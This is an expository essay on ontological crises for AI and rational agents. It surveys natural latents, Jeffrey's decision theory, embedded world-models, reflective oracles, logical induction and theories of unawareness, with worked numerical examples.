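Models that make identical predictions can differ internally, as the two programs for the five-place corridor did. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem in *Natural Latents* (2025) and associate it with the philosopher W. V. Quine. They point out that translation often succeeds in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it might refer to before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell then ask when an agent can be sure that one of its concepts has a counterpart in another agent's model.

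In their setting, two agents agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observations by a latent variable, a quantity in its model that it does not observe directly. Once an agent knows the value of its latent variable, X₁ gives it no further information about X₂. The first agent's variable is a natural latent if it also meets a redundancy condition, which requires that either observation alone is enough to work out the variable's value.

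Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is always a function of the other agent's latent variable, whatever that variable is. The other agent's variable has to carry all the information that the two observations share, which includes the value of the natural latent. They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The other agent might use X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, so the first agent's variable must be recoverable from either one alone. Both results hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately.

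Temperature is one of their examples. If a gas is in equilibrium, two separate portions of it have the same temperature, so it can be determined from either one. Given the temperature, knowing the detailed state of one portion provides no further information about the other. A quantum model that matches the classical one on how the portions are related must therefore contain something that determines the temperature. De Blanc's agent then has a reason, which its original goal did not provide, to prefer the standard quantum definition of temperature to another quantity that behaves similarly.

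The guarantee doesn't cover a goal about one particular atom, because other parts of the gas contain no record of its position. It doesn't cover the corridor either, because the two models predict different observations after three moves to the right. Agents usually change their ontology because the old one predicted badly, so the theorem helps only with observations for which both models make the same predictions.

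### Goals without a list of states

All these proposals look for a new set of states to serve as the domain of the utility function. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does without a list of basic states. It assigns both probabilities and utilities, which Jeffrey called desirabilities, to propositions such as "the film is a thriller". These play the role of events. If p₁, p₂, … are mutually exclusive ways for p to be true that together cover every way, then

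Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

The desirability of an event is the average desirability of its parts, weighted by how probable each part is if the event occurs. The parts can themselves be uncertain events with parts of their own. Suppose you are going to the cinema and have these opinions:

| | Easy language | Hard language |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller | probability 0.4, desirability 8 | probability 0.2, desirability 5 |
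| Comedy | probability 0.1, desirability 4 | probability 0.3, desirability 0 |

The desirability of a thriller is (0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 5) / 0.6 = 7, and that of a comedy is (0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.4 = 1. Going to the cinema is worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6. If you divide the possibilities by language instead, easy films have a desirability of 7.2 and hard ones 2, and the average is again 4.6. You get the same answer however you divide the event, so you can stop at whatever level of detail you have reached.

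Savage's theory is stricter because it requires outcomes that are specific in every way that matters, as *Decision Theory* explains. Someone who likes lemonade better on hot days can't use "I drink lemonade this weekend" as an outcome. They have to include the weather, and perhaps who they are with.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences obeying certain axioms fit Jeffrey's formula. The distinctive axiom, averaging, says that if A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" lies between the desirability of A and that of B. Bolker also assumed that the agent can always divide an event further, for example by how some coin would land. The theory therefore has no fully detailed states, because such a state could not be divided.

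In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski recommends Jeffrey's framework partly because of ontological crises. Demski argues against the view that a utility function takes a complete description of the physical world and computes a number from it. An agent with such a function has to replace the function's domain whenever its theory of physics changes. In Jeffrey's framework, an agent can value a comfortable chair without knowing what chairs are made of. When the agent learns new physics, it can describe finer events, but "there is a comfortable chair here" is still an event with a desirability.

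Demski also objects to the requirement that a program be able to compute utilities. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a certain button eventually, no matter when. A program that reads the history of the world can report success when it reaches a press, but can never report failure, because the press might still come. So no program can compute this utility function, even though the goal is clear and an agent can have sensible expectations about it.

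Another argument for the framework is that an agent that is part of the physical world should be able to have beliefs about its own acts and should not have to rank things it considers impossible. Savage's theory has trouble with both requirements. It keeps acts separate from the events that have probabilities, and, as *Decision Theory* points out, it requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. One such function yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" in a state where the weather is cold. In Jeffrey's theory, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and preferences cover only propositions with a probability above zero.

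This exclusion of impossible events limits how the framework can handle replacing the set of possibilities. London and Mohseni write Bolker's result as U(A) = v(A) / P(A), where v adds up the value in the parts of A, weighted by their probabilities. For the thriller, v is 4.2 and P is 0.6, so U is 7. If an agent becomes certain that there is no caloric, "the tank is full of caloric" has probability zero, and its utility becomes 0/0, which is undefined. The agent loses the desirability it had assigned to that proposition, and the formula does not determine how much it should value fast-moving molecules. An agent that keeps a tiny probability for caloric also keeps the desirability, but it may then act for the sake of a possibility it hardly believes in.

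*Decision Theory* describes a further weakness of the framework. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two events is more probable. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, perhaps for this reason. This weakness matters less to a designer who gives an agent its probabilities and desirabilities directly.

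Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps utility functions, reviewed Demski's essay and concluded that Jeffrey's framework offers only a hint of how to handle changing ontologies. A complete solution would have to specify the language the agent uses to express events and explain how observations change the desirability of those events.

The question about observations has an answer for events the agent has already considered. When the agent learns E, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E". For example, if you learn that the language is hard, the desirability of a thriller drops from 7 to 5. This rule assumes the agent already had a desirability for "A and E". An agent that has just thought of E may not have one, so Kosoy's objection is strongest for awareness growth.

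London and Mohseni partly fill this gap by requiring an agent's present desirabilities to match what it expects them to be after a refinement. However, their model starts from one complete algebra that contains every conceivable proposition, and a limited agent works with part of it, so old and new concepts share a language from the beginning. A chemist moving from caloric to molecules would first have to construct that language, including the sentences that relate amounts of caloric to molecular motion.

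## Why an agent inside its world cannot hold a complete model of it

A better-informed designer could have supplied what the faulty lists described so far were missing, such as a fifth place or a theory of molecules. Demski and Garrabrant argue, however, that no designer could give a complete and accurate model to an agent that is part of the world it models. There are four arguments for this. They differ in strength, and not all of them bear on whether the agent will need new concepts.

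### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant contrast a dualistic agent, Alexei, with an embedded agent, Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but he knows how each would respond to any series of button presses. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change him. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and is made of the same kind of parts, so events in it can damage or improve her. It may also contain copies of her, or other agents that predict what she will do.

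AIXI resembles Alexei in that, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, it assumes nothing that happens in the environment can alter its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. De Blanc's corridor agent is also dualistic. The states in its model specify where it is standing but not the contents of the memory that stores its probabilities. A complete model of the corridor with the agent in it would have to include that memory, and would determine what the agent does next.

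### The size argument

An embedded agent's memory is only part of its world. If the memory has n bits and the rest of the world has just one bit, the memory has 2ⁿ possible contents and the world has 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible states. At least two world states must then correspond to the same memory contents, so the agent cannot keep an exact record of which state the world is in. A Bayesian agent needs even more memory, because it has to store many candidate worlds and a probability for each.

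This rules out storing every detail separately, but an accurate model may not need to. A world might consist of a million cells in a ring, each black or white. At every tick, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three colours have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the law. If the world began with a single black cell, 20 bits are enough to specify which one. After a million ticks, the history contains a trillion colours, far more than an agent built from some of these cells could store. But the agent could store the 28 bits, which determine the whole history, including the contents of its own memory.

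An agent's description of itself can also be smaller than the agent. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can obtain a complete copy of its own source code. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this theorem to build programs that reason about themselves.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than its world might know the world's true physics and starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only roughly. In that case, the agent's size limits what it can calculate. If the world is a cellular automaton, for example, the agent may have to compute every tick in order to find the colour of one cell at tick one million, and it can't compute them faster than its own cells update.

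This reply works only if the world has a short description. If a coin toss had decided each cell's starting colour, specifying the first row would almost certainly take about a million bits. The agent could never store that row, but it could still know the law and the chances, so its list of hypotheses could include a true probabilistic one. The size argument therefore shows that the agent cannot know every detail, but gives little reason to think it cannot have a true theory.

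A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of this part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, cites a theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" and concludes that an agent will act less than optimally unless its model matches the world exactly. The best possible action may require an exact model, but many goals require much less. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room warm without any record of the furniture.

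### The self-reference argument

Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to map the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate, however much paper the mapmaker has.

The argument is conclusive when a definite prediction reaches someone who is able and determined to falsify it. It doesn't apply to a map of a mountain range, because the mountains don't change in response to the map, and many reactions to a prediction are harmless. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p of a traffic jam, and some drivers who hear the forecast stay at home, so that the true probability is 0.9 − 0.6p. A forecast of 0.9 is then wrong, because announcing it lowers the true probability to 0.36. But a forecast of 0.5625 is correct, since 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625. At least one correct forecast exists whenever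 the true probability varies continuously with the announced one. The mapmaker has no equivalent correct prediction, because the road builders' reaction jumps from one route to another.

A complete model would also include the agent's own choice, and knowing that choice in advance can make choosing harder. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10 and is already certain it will take the $10. It then can't evaluate taking the $5 by conditioning on that act, because the act has probability zero and the calculation gives 0/0.

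An agent that relies on proofs instead can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

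Making the agent slightly unsure of its choice removes the 0/0 but doesn't guarantee sensible answers. An agent might always turn left because it expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. These examples don't settle whether a complete self-model can exist, but they show that an agent with one would need a better way to consider acts it won't perform.

### The computability argument

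AIXI's list contains only environments that a computer program can simulate. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so the list leaves out any world that contains AIXI. Giving the programs an oracle would enlarge the list but leave the same problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, such as whether a given program ever halts. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that with an ordinary oracle, the best predictor over the larger list is again too hard for the programs on that list to compute. The problem recurs with a stronger oracle.

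A similar difficulty arises on real computers. If an agent runs a thousand programs for one second each to make one prediction, it needs more than a quarter of an hour, so it is too slow to be one of those programs.

Wyeth and Hutter examine how the omission can harm an agent's predictions. Their "joint AIXI" treats its actions and observations as one sequence and predicts both with Solomonoff's mixture. Since the agent's actions come from a process outside its list, they consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their simplest environment, the reward at each step equals the action, which is 0 or 1. They show that for some series of actions, the mixture never reliably learns this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards tends to zero. They don't know whether joint AIXI would choose such actions itself. Rescaling the predictions at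 each step so that they sum to 1 removes the failure in deterministic environments.

The argument applies to particular agents and their lists, and doesn't show that every agent must be missing from its own list. Game theorists had a small counterexample to that broader claim long before. Each player in a game is part of the other players' world. A player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the others will actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition in 1993 with an example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains in each round by defecting but both players do better if both cooperate. Every strategy on the players' list cooperates until some round t, or forever, and switches permanently to defection if anyone defects earlier. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, a best reply is also on the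 list. For two decades nobody found a rich list with this property, and several theorems seemed to rule one out.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use that same oracle. A year later, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used it to construct a large class of strategies with a grain of truth. A program can query the oracle on whether program T, given the history x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

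That last clause matters for a program that queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. Randomising therefore allows a consistent answer, which the road builders' jump had ruled out. The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that the oracle can answer all possible queries consistently at once.

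A program can estimate the probability that another program will produce a given output by asking the oracle whether that probability is above or below different values. Ten queries narrow it down to an interval of about 0.001. The program never has to run the other one, so two players who predict each other don't end up simulating each other forever. A mixture over all programs that use the oracle can itself be one of those programs. A Bayesian agent built this way therefore includes itself and other agents like it among the hypotheses it considers.

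Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players who use such a list in a known, repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The 2016 paper focused on unknown games and did not fully prove this case. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If the players care little about later rounds, both end up choosing almost at random.

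An earlier impossibility theorem by John Nachbar assumed that every randomised strategy on the list has a deterministic counterpart that only picks actions the randomised one is reasonably likely to take. The new list violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that in round t does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the t-th program. No deterministic program can therefore agree with that strategy in every round.

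The construction has several costs:

- All the players must share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.
- If a program may never halt, the oracle assigns the leftover probability arbitrarily. For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle can treat the probability of 1 as anything from 0.3 to 0.5.
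- No program can compute the answers outright. For some reflective oracles, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nothing indicates when they have settled.

### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to agents that are uncertain about their own future actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. They also propose a different oracle, which answers queries only about the mixture's predictions and leaves out the probability of programs that never halt. But all agents must then share a prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which rules out optimal planning over an infinite future.

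An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what other agents will choose. When it plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can expect the copy to cooperate if it cooperates. Solomonoff's prior supports such inferences because a universe where two agents share a design often has a shorter description than one where they don't.

Even if the true universe is among the possibilities the agent considers, the agent learns only about what happens, and may stay wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. It might believe that any departure from its habits would be disastrous, and so never test that belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in general games, any set of deterministic policies can be a best response to some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts.

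Kusum shows that an agent can learn part of its world without a model of the rest. Suppose every even bit in a series repeats the bit before it, which is the rule joint AIXI could fail to learn, and the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that applies the copying rule to the even bits and uses the agent's own forecasts for the odd ones. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis is on the agent's list, so the loss bound for Solomonoff's scheme applies to it. The agent and the hypothesis make identical predictions for the odd bits, so their losses can differ only on the even ones. If the hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, the agent's total loss on the even bits is at most 100 × ln 2. The agent loses at least ln 2 each time it gives the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times, however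 long the series is.

### The logical argument

No program can meet the standard theory's requirement of logical omniscience, which means knowing every consequence of one's beliefs. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can correctly settle every question in a consistent theory that includes arithmetic. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, similarly, no computable probability distribution is consistent with everything such a theory implies.

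This is probably the strongest of the four arguments, because it applies to every computable agent, however large its memory. It also affects ordinary learning, because to condition on an observation, the agent must compute the probability that each hypothesis assigns to it, and this may take longer than the agent has. Using a prior over mathematical claims and updating it on each new proof does not fully solve this. No computable prior of this kind contains a fully correct hypothesis, and the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth as proofs accumulate.

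*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) offers a different standard, which treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each day, every sentence in a fixed formal language has a price between 0 and 1, and a share in it pays 1 if the sentence is true. A separate program keeps listing newly proved theorems. The traders are programs that must compute their trades for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

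A trader's holdings can have any value consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these possible values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit over time. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits the market.

Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 0.20 for digits that nobody has yet computed. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader that sells one share per digit, and waits for earlier bets to settle before making many more, receives 200 over 1,000 digits and pays out about 100. The trader could repeat this forever, so to meet the criterion, the market must in the long run correct its prices. The agent ends up giving each uncomputed digit a reasonable probability of about 0.10 of being a 7, even though a logically omniscient agent would give it a probability of 0 or 1.

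Garrabrant and colleagues also gave a program that satisfies the criterion. Each day it simulates a market with a growing group of traders on limited budgets, and looks for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. These prices can change when a calculation finishes, without any new observation. The market can also price sentences about its own prices. For a series of sentences of the form "today's price of this sentence is below 1/2", the price approaches 1/2, similar to the reflective oracle's coin toss.

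The guarantees apply in the long run, so an agent can't use them to judge how good its prices are today. The program is also slower than the traders it has to resist. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* sees this as typical of ideal theories, in which the rule "find the best practical strategy and follow it" is itself impractical. Another commenter replies that searching every line of play in chess is impractical too, but searching a few moves ahead works well. The first commenter answers that many methods approach the same ideal in the limit, just as many series converge to π, and the ideal doesn't explain why one method works better than another when stopped early. That seems right as a warning to engineers, but the market still shows that an agent can reason well without knowing all the consequences of its beliefs.

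The replies differ in which arguments they answer.

| Argument | Short, true laws | Reflective oracles | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | answered for the laws, but not for every detail | not answered | not answered |
| Self-reference | not answered | answered, with probabilities in place of definite predictions | answered in the long run |
| Computability | not answered | answered by putting the agent on its own list | avoided, because a program can compute the prices |
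| Logic | not answered | not answered, because the agents have unlimited computing power | answered in the long run |

### Missing answers and missing concepts

An agent that knows the 28 bits behind the world of cells can form the sentence "cell 500,000 is black at tick one million". It might give this a probability of 1/2 because it has no time to calculate the answer. More calculation would change the probability, but the goal of making that cell black would be clear throughout. The agent's model is incomplete in that it leaves many questions unanswered, but the agent has the concepts to ask them.

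De Blanc's four-place agent, by contrast, can easily calculate everything its model implies, but it cannot represent a fifth place. A larger memory or a faster processor would not help, so this agent, unlike the other, needs a new ontology.

None of the four arguments shows that an embedded agent lacks the right concepts. The computability argument comes closest, because whole hypotheses are missing from AIXI's list. Adding them expands the set of possibilities, so the agent may need utilities for the new states, but the old states keep their meaning.

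Logical induction doesn't supply missing concepts either, because it assigns probabilities only to sentences in a language that someone has already chosen. If the language described heat only as caloric, its probabilities for what the caloric theory implies would become more accurate, but it would never assign one to a sentence about molecules. If the language were as rich as set theory, sentences describing the mathematics of molecular motion would already have probabilities, but the agent would still have to discover which of them described the hot tank in front of it.

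A small agent may also use several partial models because it can't hold a complete one. One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* gives the example of grouping the same people into families, organizations or ideologies. None of these groupings is more fundamental than the others, and each suits different problems. The commenter suggests that an agent could protect its values by keeping the model in which it first defined them, even as it adds others. That would work as long as the agent had room for the old model and still believed the model described something real.

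## Whether ontological crises recur without end

An agent that keeps its old model beside newer ones may postpone an ontological crisis, but it might later lose the old model too, and then the model that replaces it. One argument that this never ends has four steps:

1. An agent that is part of its world always has an incomplete model of it.
2. Such an agent keeps finding errors that it can't repair by conditioning.
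3. Each of these repairs changes its state space.
4. Each change of state space disturbs its goal.

Step 1 is true if "incomplete" means only that the agent can't store every detail or work out everything its beliefs imply. But an agent can be ignorant in this sense forever without needing a new concept. The agent in the world of cells, for example, knows the law of its world but can't calculate a distant cell's colour in time. The other three steps therefore need separate support.

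### Errors that never come to light

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) shows that an agent with beliefs about causes can be wrong and never find out. A causal model is a set of equations that determine each variable, such as the number of snakes in a city, from other variables. In each period the agent sets some variables, observes some of the results and receives a utility. The true model never changes, though conditions may vary randomly between periods.

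The agent updates by Bayes' theorem as long as some model it believes possible allows for what it sees. If it sees something that all those models rule out, it needs fallback beliefs. Halpern and colleagues supply these with a conditional probability system, which contains a probability distribution μ_F for every non-empty set F of causal models. The agent uses μ_F once the evidence has narrowed the possibilities to F, even if it had given F probability zero. The distributions must satisfy

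μ_F(F) = 1 and μ_F(F″) = μ_F′(F″) · μ_F(F′)

where F″ is part of F′, and F′ is part of F. If μ_F(F′) is above zero, the second rule is ordinary conditioning. If it is zero, the rule reduces to 0 = 0 and doesn't restrict the fallback beliefs.

One of their examples is a story from colonial India, in which the Governor offers a bounty for dead cobras. On a scale from 0 to 2, he expects the snake population to fall from 1 to 0. Including the cost of the bounty, he expects a utility of −1 if he offers it and −2 if he doesn't. But people breed cobras to collect the money, many snakes escape, the population rises to 2, and the Governor's utility is −5. This outcome was impossible under his model, so he switches to his fallback beliefs, which happen to be correct, and withdraws the bounty.

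The Aitions, an invented tribe, never get such a surprise. They perform a ritual before dawn every day because they are certain that the sun would not rise without it, and every day the sun rises. Skipping the ritual once would prove them wrong, but they never skip it because they expect a utility of 0 from skipping it and 9 from performing it. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, meaning that the agent's action is the best one given its beliefs and the action's results never change those beliefs.

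They also prove that the agent always reaches a steady state if nothing in the environment is random and the agent's initial set of models includes the true one. Each change of belief rules out at least one of finitely many models, so revision eventually ends, although the final beliefs may be false. Step 2 therefore does not follow from step 1, because an error in a model surprises the agent only if the agent does something that exposes it.

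### Revising forever with the same list

An agent can also keep changing its mind without changing its state space. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly goes left or right and receives a payoff of 1 or 0. It considers only two models, both false.

| | Chance of a payoff on the right | Chance of a payoff on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Model R | 75% | 50% |
| Model L | 50% | 75% |
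| Truth | 50% | 50% |

An agent that favors model R goes right and gets a payoff half the time, as model L predicts. One success and one failure multiply the odds in favor of R by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a lead of 10 to 1 disappears after about 16 tries. The agent then goes left, where the evidence favors R again, and it keeps switching forever. Conditioning can't repair the agent's error, and the agent doesn't repair it any other way. Its goal of getting the payoff stays clear throughout.

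Even when the Governor changes his mind, the formal list of models stays the same, because it already included the model with snake breeding, at probability zero. Halpern and colleagues suggest that one could interpret him as unaware that people might breed snakes. On that interpretation he does need new states, but the conditional probability system specifies only what he ends up believing, not how he came to think of snake breeding.

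The size of an agent's memory also limits how many new ontologies it can have. A memory of n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible contents, so an agent whose memory never grows must eventually return to ontologies it has held before. Only an agent that keeps adding memory, for example by building larger machines, could go through an endless series of new ontologies.

### Minds that keep gaining concepts

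The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has written several essays about minds that do keep growing. *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023) argues that new ideas flow into a creative mind for as long as it operates. Some ideas are "essentially provisional", meaning they are never complete because the mind's further growth will always require changes to them. The mind's values may also shift constantly, especially before it has settled on pursuing one kind of world.

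The earlier essay *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values* (2022) describes an agent's values as directions in which it pushes the world. These values therefore depend on which possible worlds the agent's concepts let it distinguish. When the agent absorbs a new concept, there may be several ways to restate its old values, with nothing to decide between them. Benson-Tilsen presents this as a dilemma. If the agent fully absorbs the new understanding, its values shift. If it keeps the new understanding separate, another part of the mind has to do the thinking that makes the understanding useful, and that part may have aims that conflict with the agent's own.

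Benson-Tilsen also says it is "not clear" that values have to change, and suggests an alternative. The agent could consult its new understanding but act on it only when the predicted results have an unambiguous meaning in its old concepts. In the five-place corridor, an agent that wanted to be at the third of four places would then have no clear reason to go anywhere. This policy protects the old goal, but the agent forgoes every opportunity it can describe only in new terms.

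New ideas also differ in how much of a mind they change. In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), Benson-Tilsen compares most new ideas to new words, which fit into a language without altering it. A few are more like a change of grammar, which affects how many existing words work together. People often cite the move from Newtonian to quantum physics as an ontological crisis, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that it changes most people's thinking this deeply. They keep separate sets of ideas for everyday objects and for Newtonian, relativistic and quantum physics, each with its own uses and only loosely connected to the others.

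A goal can also stay fixed while the agent's understanding keeps changing. Benson-Tilsen's example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A new insight could always change his view of a position, but an observer could still guess that he would win. No such insight could make "checkmate" ambiguous, because the rules of chess define it.

A participant in the online dialogue *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'* argues that throughout their lives, not only while growing up, agents meet new kinds of things they have not yet formed attitudes towards. This seems right, but it does not establish step 4. As de Canson notes, Earman listed conversations with friends, idle speculation and dreams among the things that constantly introduce new possibilities. If every new possibility disturbed a goal, people would be in crisis most days. Another passage in the dialogue makes the more careful claim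 that an agent must rework its preferences if it defined them using concepts from the old ontology. Whether a change of concepts causes a crisis therefore depends on what the goal refers to. For example, a goal that people can state in terms of chairs may survive any number of changes in physical theory.

### The record of abandoned theories

The history of science is the best evidence that replacements will continue. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), the mathematician Henri Poincaré described how people outside science see theories abandoned one after another and conclude that today's theories will be abandoned too. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan developed this thought by listing a dozen once-successful theories whose central terms, such as caloric, phlogiston and the ether, we now think refer to nothing. Laudan guessed that there were about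 six such theories for every successful past theory whose terms we still accept. Philosophers use the name "pessimistic induction" for the inference from this record that present theories will probably fail too.

Laudan's cases can cause an ontological crisis, because a goal about caloric loses its object when caloric turns out not to exist. But Poincaré did not accept the pessimistic conclusion. Augustin Fresnel had worked out how much light a surface reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in an ether. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory gives the same equations, which predict that the front surface of a typical pane of glass reflects about 4% of the light that strikes it head-on. Physicists kept Fresnel's equations and changed their account of what was vibrating. A lens maker who wanted less glare could therefore keep the same goal and the same calculations.

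Later theories often recover earlier ones as limits in this way. Relativity gives a different kinetic energy from Newton's formula, ½mv², but at low speeds the difference is about ¾ · v²/c² of the total, where c is the speed of light. For a space station orbiting at 7.7 km/s, this is about one part in two billion.

A new theory can reproduce the old theory's numbers without keeping its concepts. In Newton's physics, any two events either happen at the same time or don't. In relativity, the answer depends on how the observer is moving. For events a distance L apart, observers with a relative speed v can disagree by about vL/c². For two people on opposite sides of the Earth, one walking and one standing still, this is less than a billionth of a second, so anyone who wants two clocks to strike together can ignore it. For the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, walking speed makes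 a difference of between four and five days. Someone who wanted to celebrate at the very moment a star exploded there would have to choose which observer's definition of that moment to use. Ordinary goals survive the change to relativity because people formed them at speeds and distances where Newton's physics is nearly correct. An agent that works on a much larger scale could rely less on that approximation.

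### Whether slower change means an end to change

In the comments on the forum post *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a sceptic points out that physicists were very satisfied with their theories in the late nineteenth century, just before relativity and quantum theory. A more optimistic commenter agrees, but argues that science has since been running out of large mistakes to correct. Major paradigm shifts have become rarer even though there are far more scientists now than a century ago, which suggests that our ontology already fits much of the world fairly well. The sceptic replies that scientists can test only predictions, and cannot directly measure whether the entities in their theories are the right ones.

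The optimist concedes that the evidence is only suggestive. Scientists might have become less original, though the optimist thinks this very unlikely. Some fields might be too hard for human methods, and an AI with different abilities might then make rapid progress in them. Or science might have reached something like the Aitions' steady state, in which the experiments that researchers can afford all agree with a theory that would fail elsewhere.

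The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach makes a related argument against the pessimistic induction. If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, about 97% of all the work ever done belongs to the last 100 years, but most of Laudan's examples are older than that. Theories that have survived the recent work have therefore passed far more tests than the caloric theory did. This is a good reason to expect fewer replacements in well-tested fields, though a weaker one where all the tests cover similar conditions.

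The sceptic's point about truth matters less to recurrence than it might seem, because a wrong ontology that nobody ever replaces causes no further crises. The rate of change matters more, but it can fall whether or not crises eventually end. If crises in different centuries are independent, and the chance of one is 1/2 in the first century, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, the expected number over all time is only 1, and crises almost surely end. If the chances are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the expected number grows without limit, and the agent almost surely goes through infinitely many. Over the first three centuries the expected numbers are about 0.9 and 1.1, so nobody could tell which pattern holds from a record as short as that of modern science.

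Theories therefore seem likely to change again, at least in fields that scientists understand poorly, but neither the record nor the argument from incompleteness shows that crises will never stop.

### Allowing for a surprise

An agent that expects its list of possibilities to change could try to prepare. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) extend their earlier theory to people who believe they may discover outcomes they can't yet imagine. They add an outcome x, "none of the above", to the known ones. A state specifies the outcome of each available act, so two acts with three possible outcomes each (two known outcomes and x) give 3² = 9 states. Four of these are fully describable, and the other five contain at least one x.

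When the person discovers a third outcome, the total rises to 4² = 16 states, of which nine are fully describable. The originally describable states keep their probability ratios, and so do the events that correspond to the other five original states. But the rule doesn't determine how the total probability of further discoveries changes. In a 2014 draft of the paper, Karni and Vierø give examples of it falling and rising. Each newly explored region of the Earth left less to explore, while the discoveries of relativity and the structure of DNA raised new questions and made people feel more ignorant than before. A person whose probability of further discovery never falls must think that there will always be more outcomes to discover.

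The person also assigns a utility to x, which is high if the unknown is exciting and low if it is frightening. Karni and Vierø illustrate this with a choice between sailing from Spain to India by the familiar route around Africa and trying a new route westward. Suppose reaching India is worth 10 and sinking is worth 0. The familiar route succeeds with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 8. On the western route, the ship reaches India with probability 0.6, sinks with probability 0.1 and meets something unknown with probability 0.3. The expected utility of this route is 6 + 0.3 · U(x), so the captain should go west only if U(x) is more than about 6.7.

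This lets the captain choose before leaving, but it represents everything the voyage might discover with a single number. As in Karni and Vierø's earlier theory, a discovery never changes how the person ranks gambles on familiar outcomes. That is reasonable if the captain still wants to reach India after finding a new continent. The assumption would fail in a replacement, where the familiar outcomes no longer make sense, so the theory covers expansions but not the hardest ontological crises.

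Halpern and colleagues make a similar change to their causal agent. It now gives each action a probability ξ(a) of producing something it can't explain, and assigns a value v* to such a surprise. The value of an action becomes

ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (its value if no such surprise occurs)

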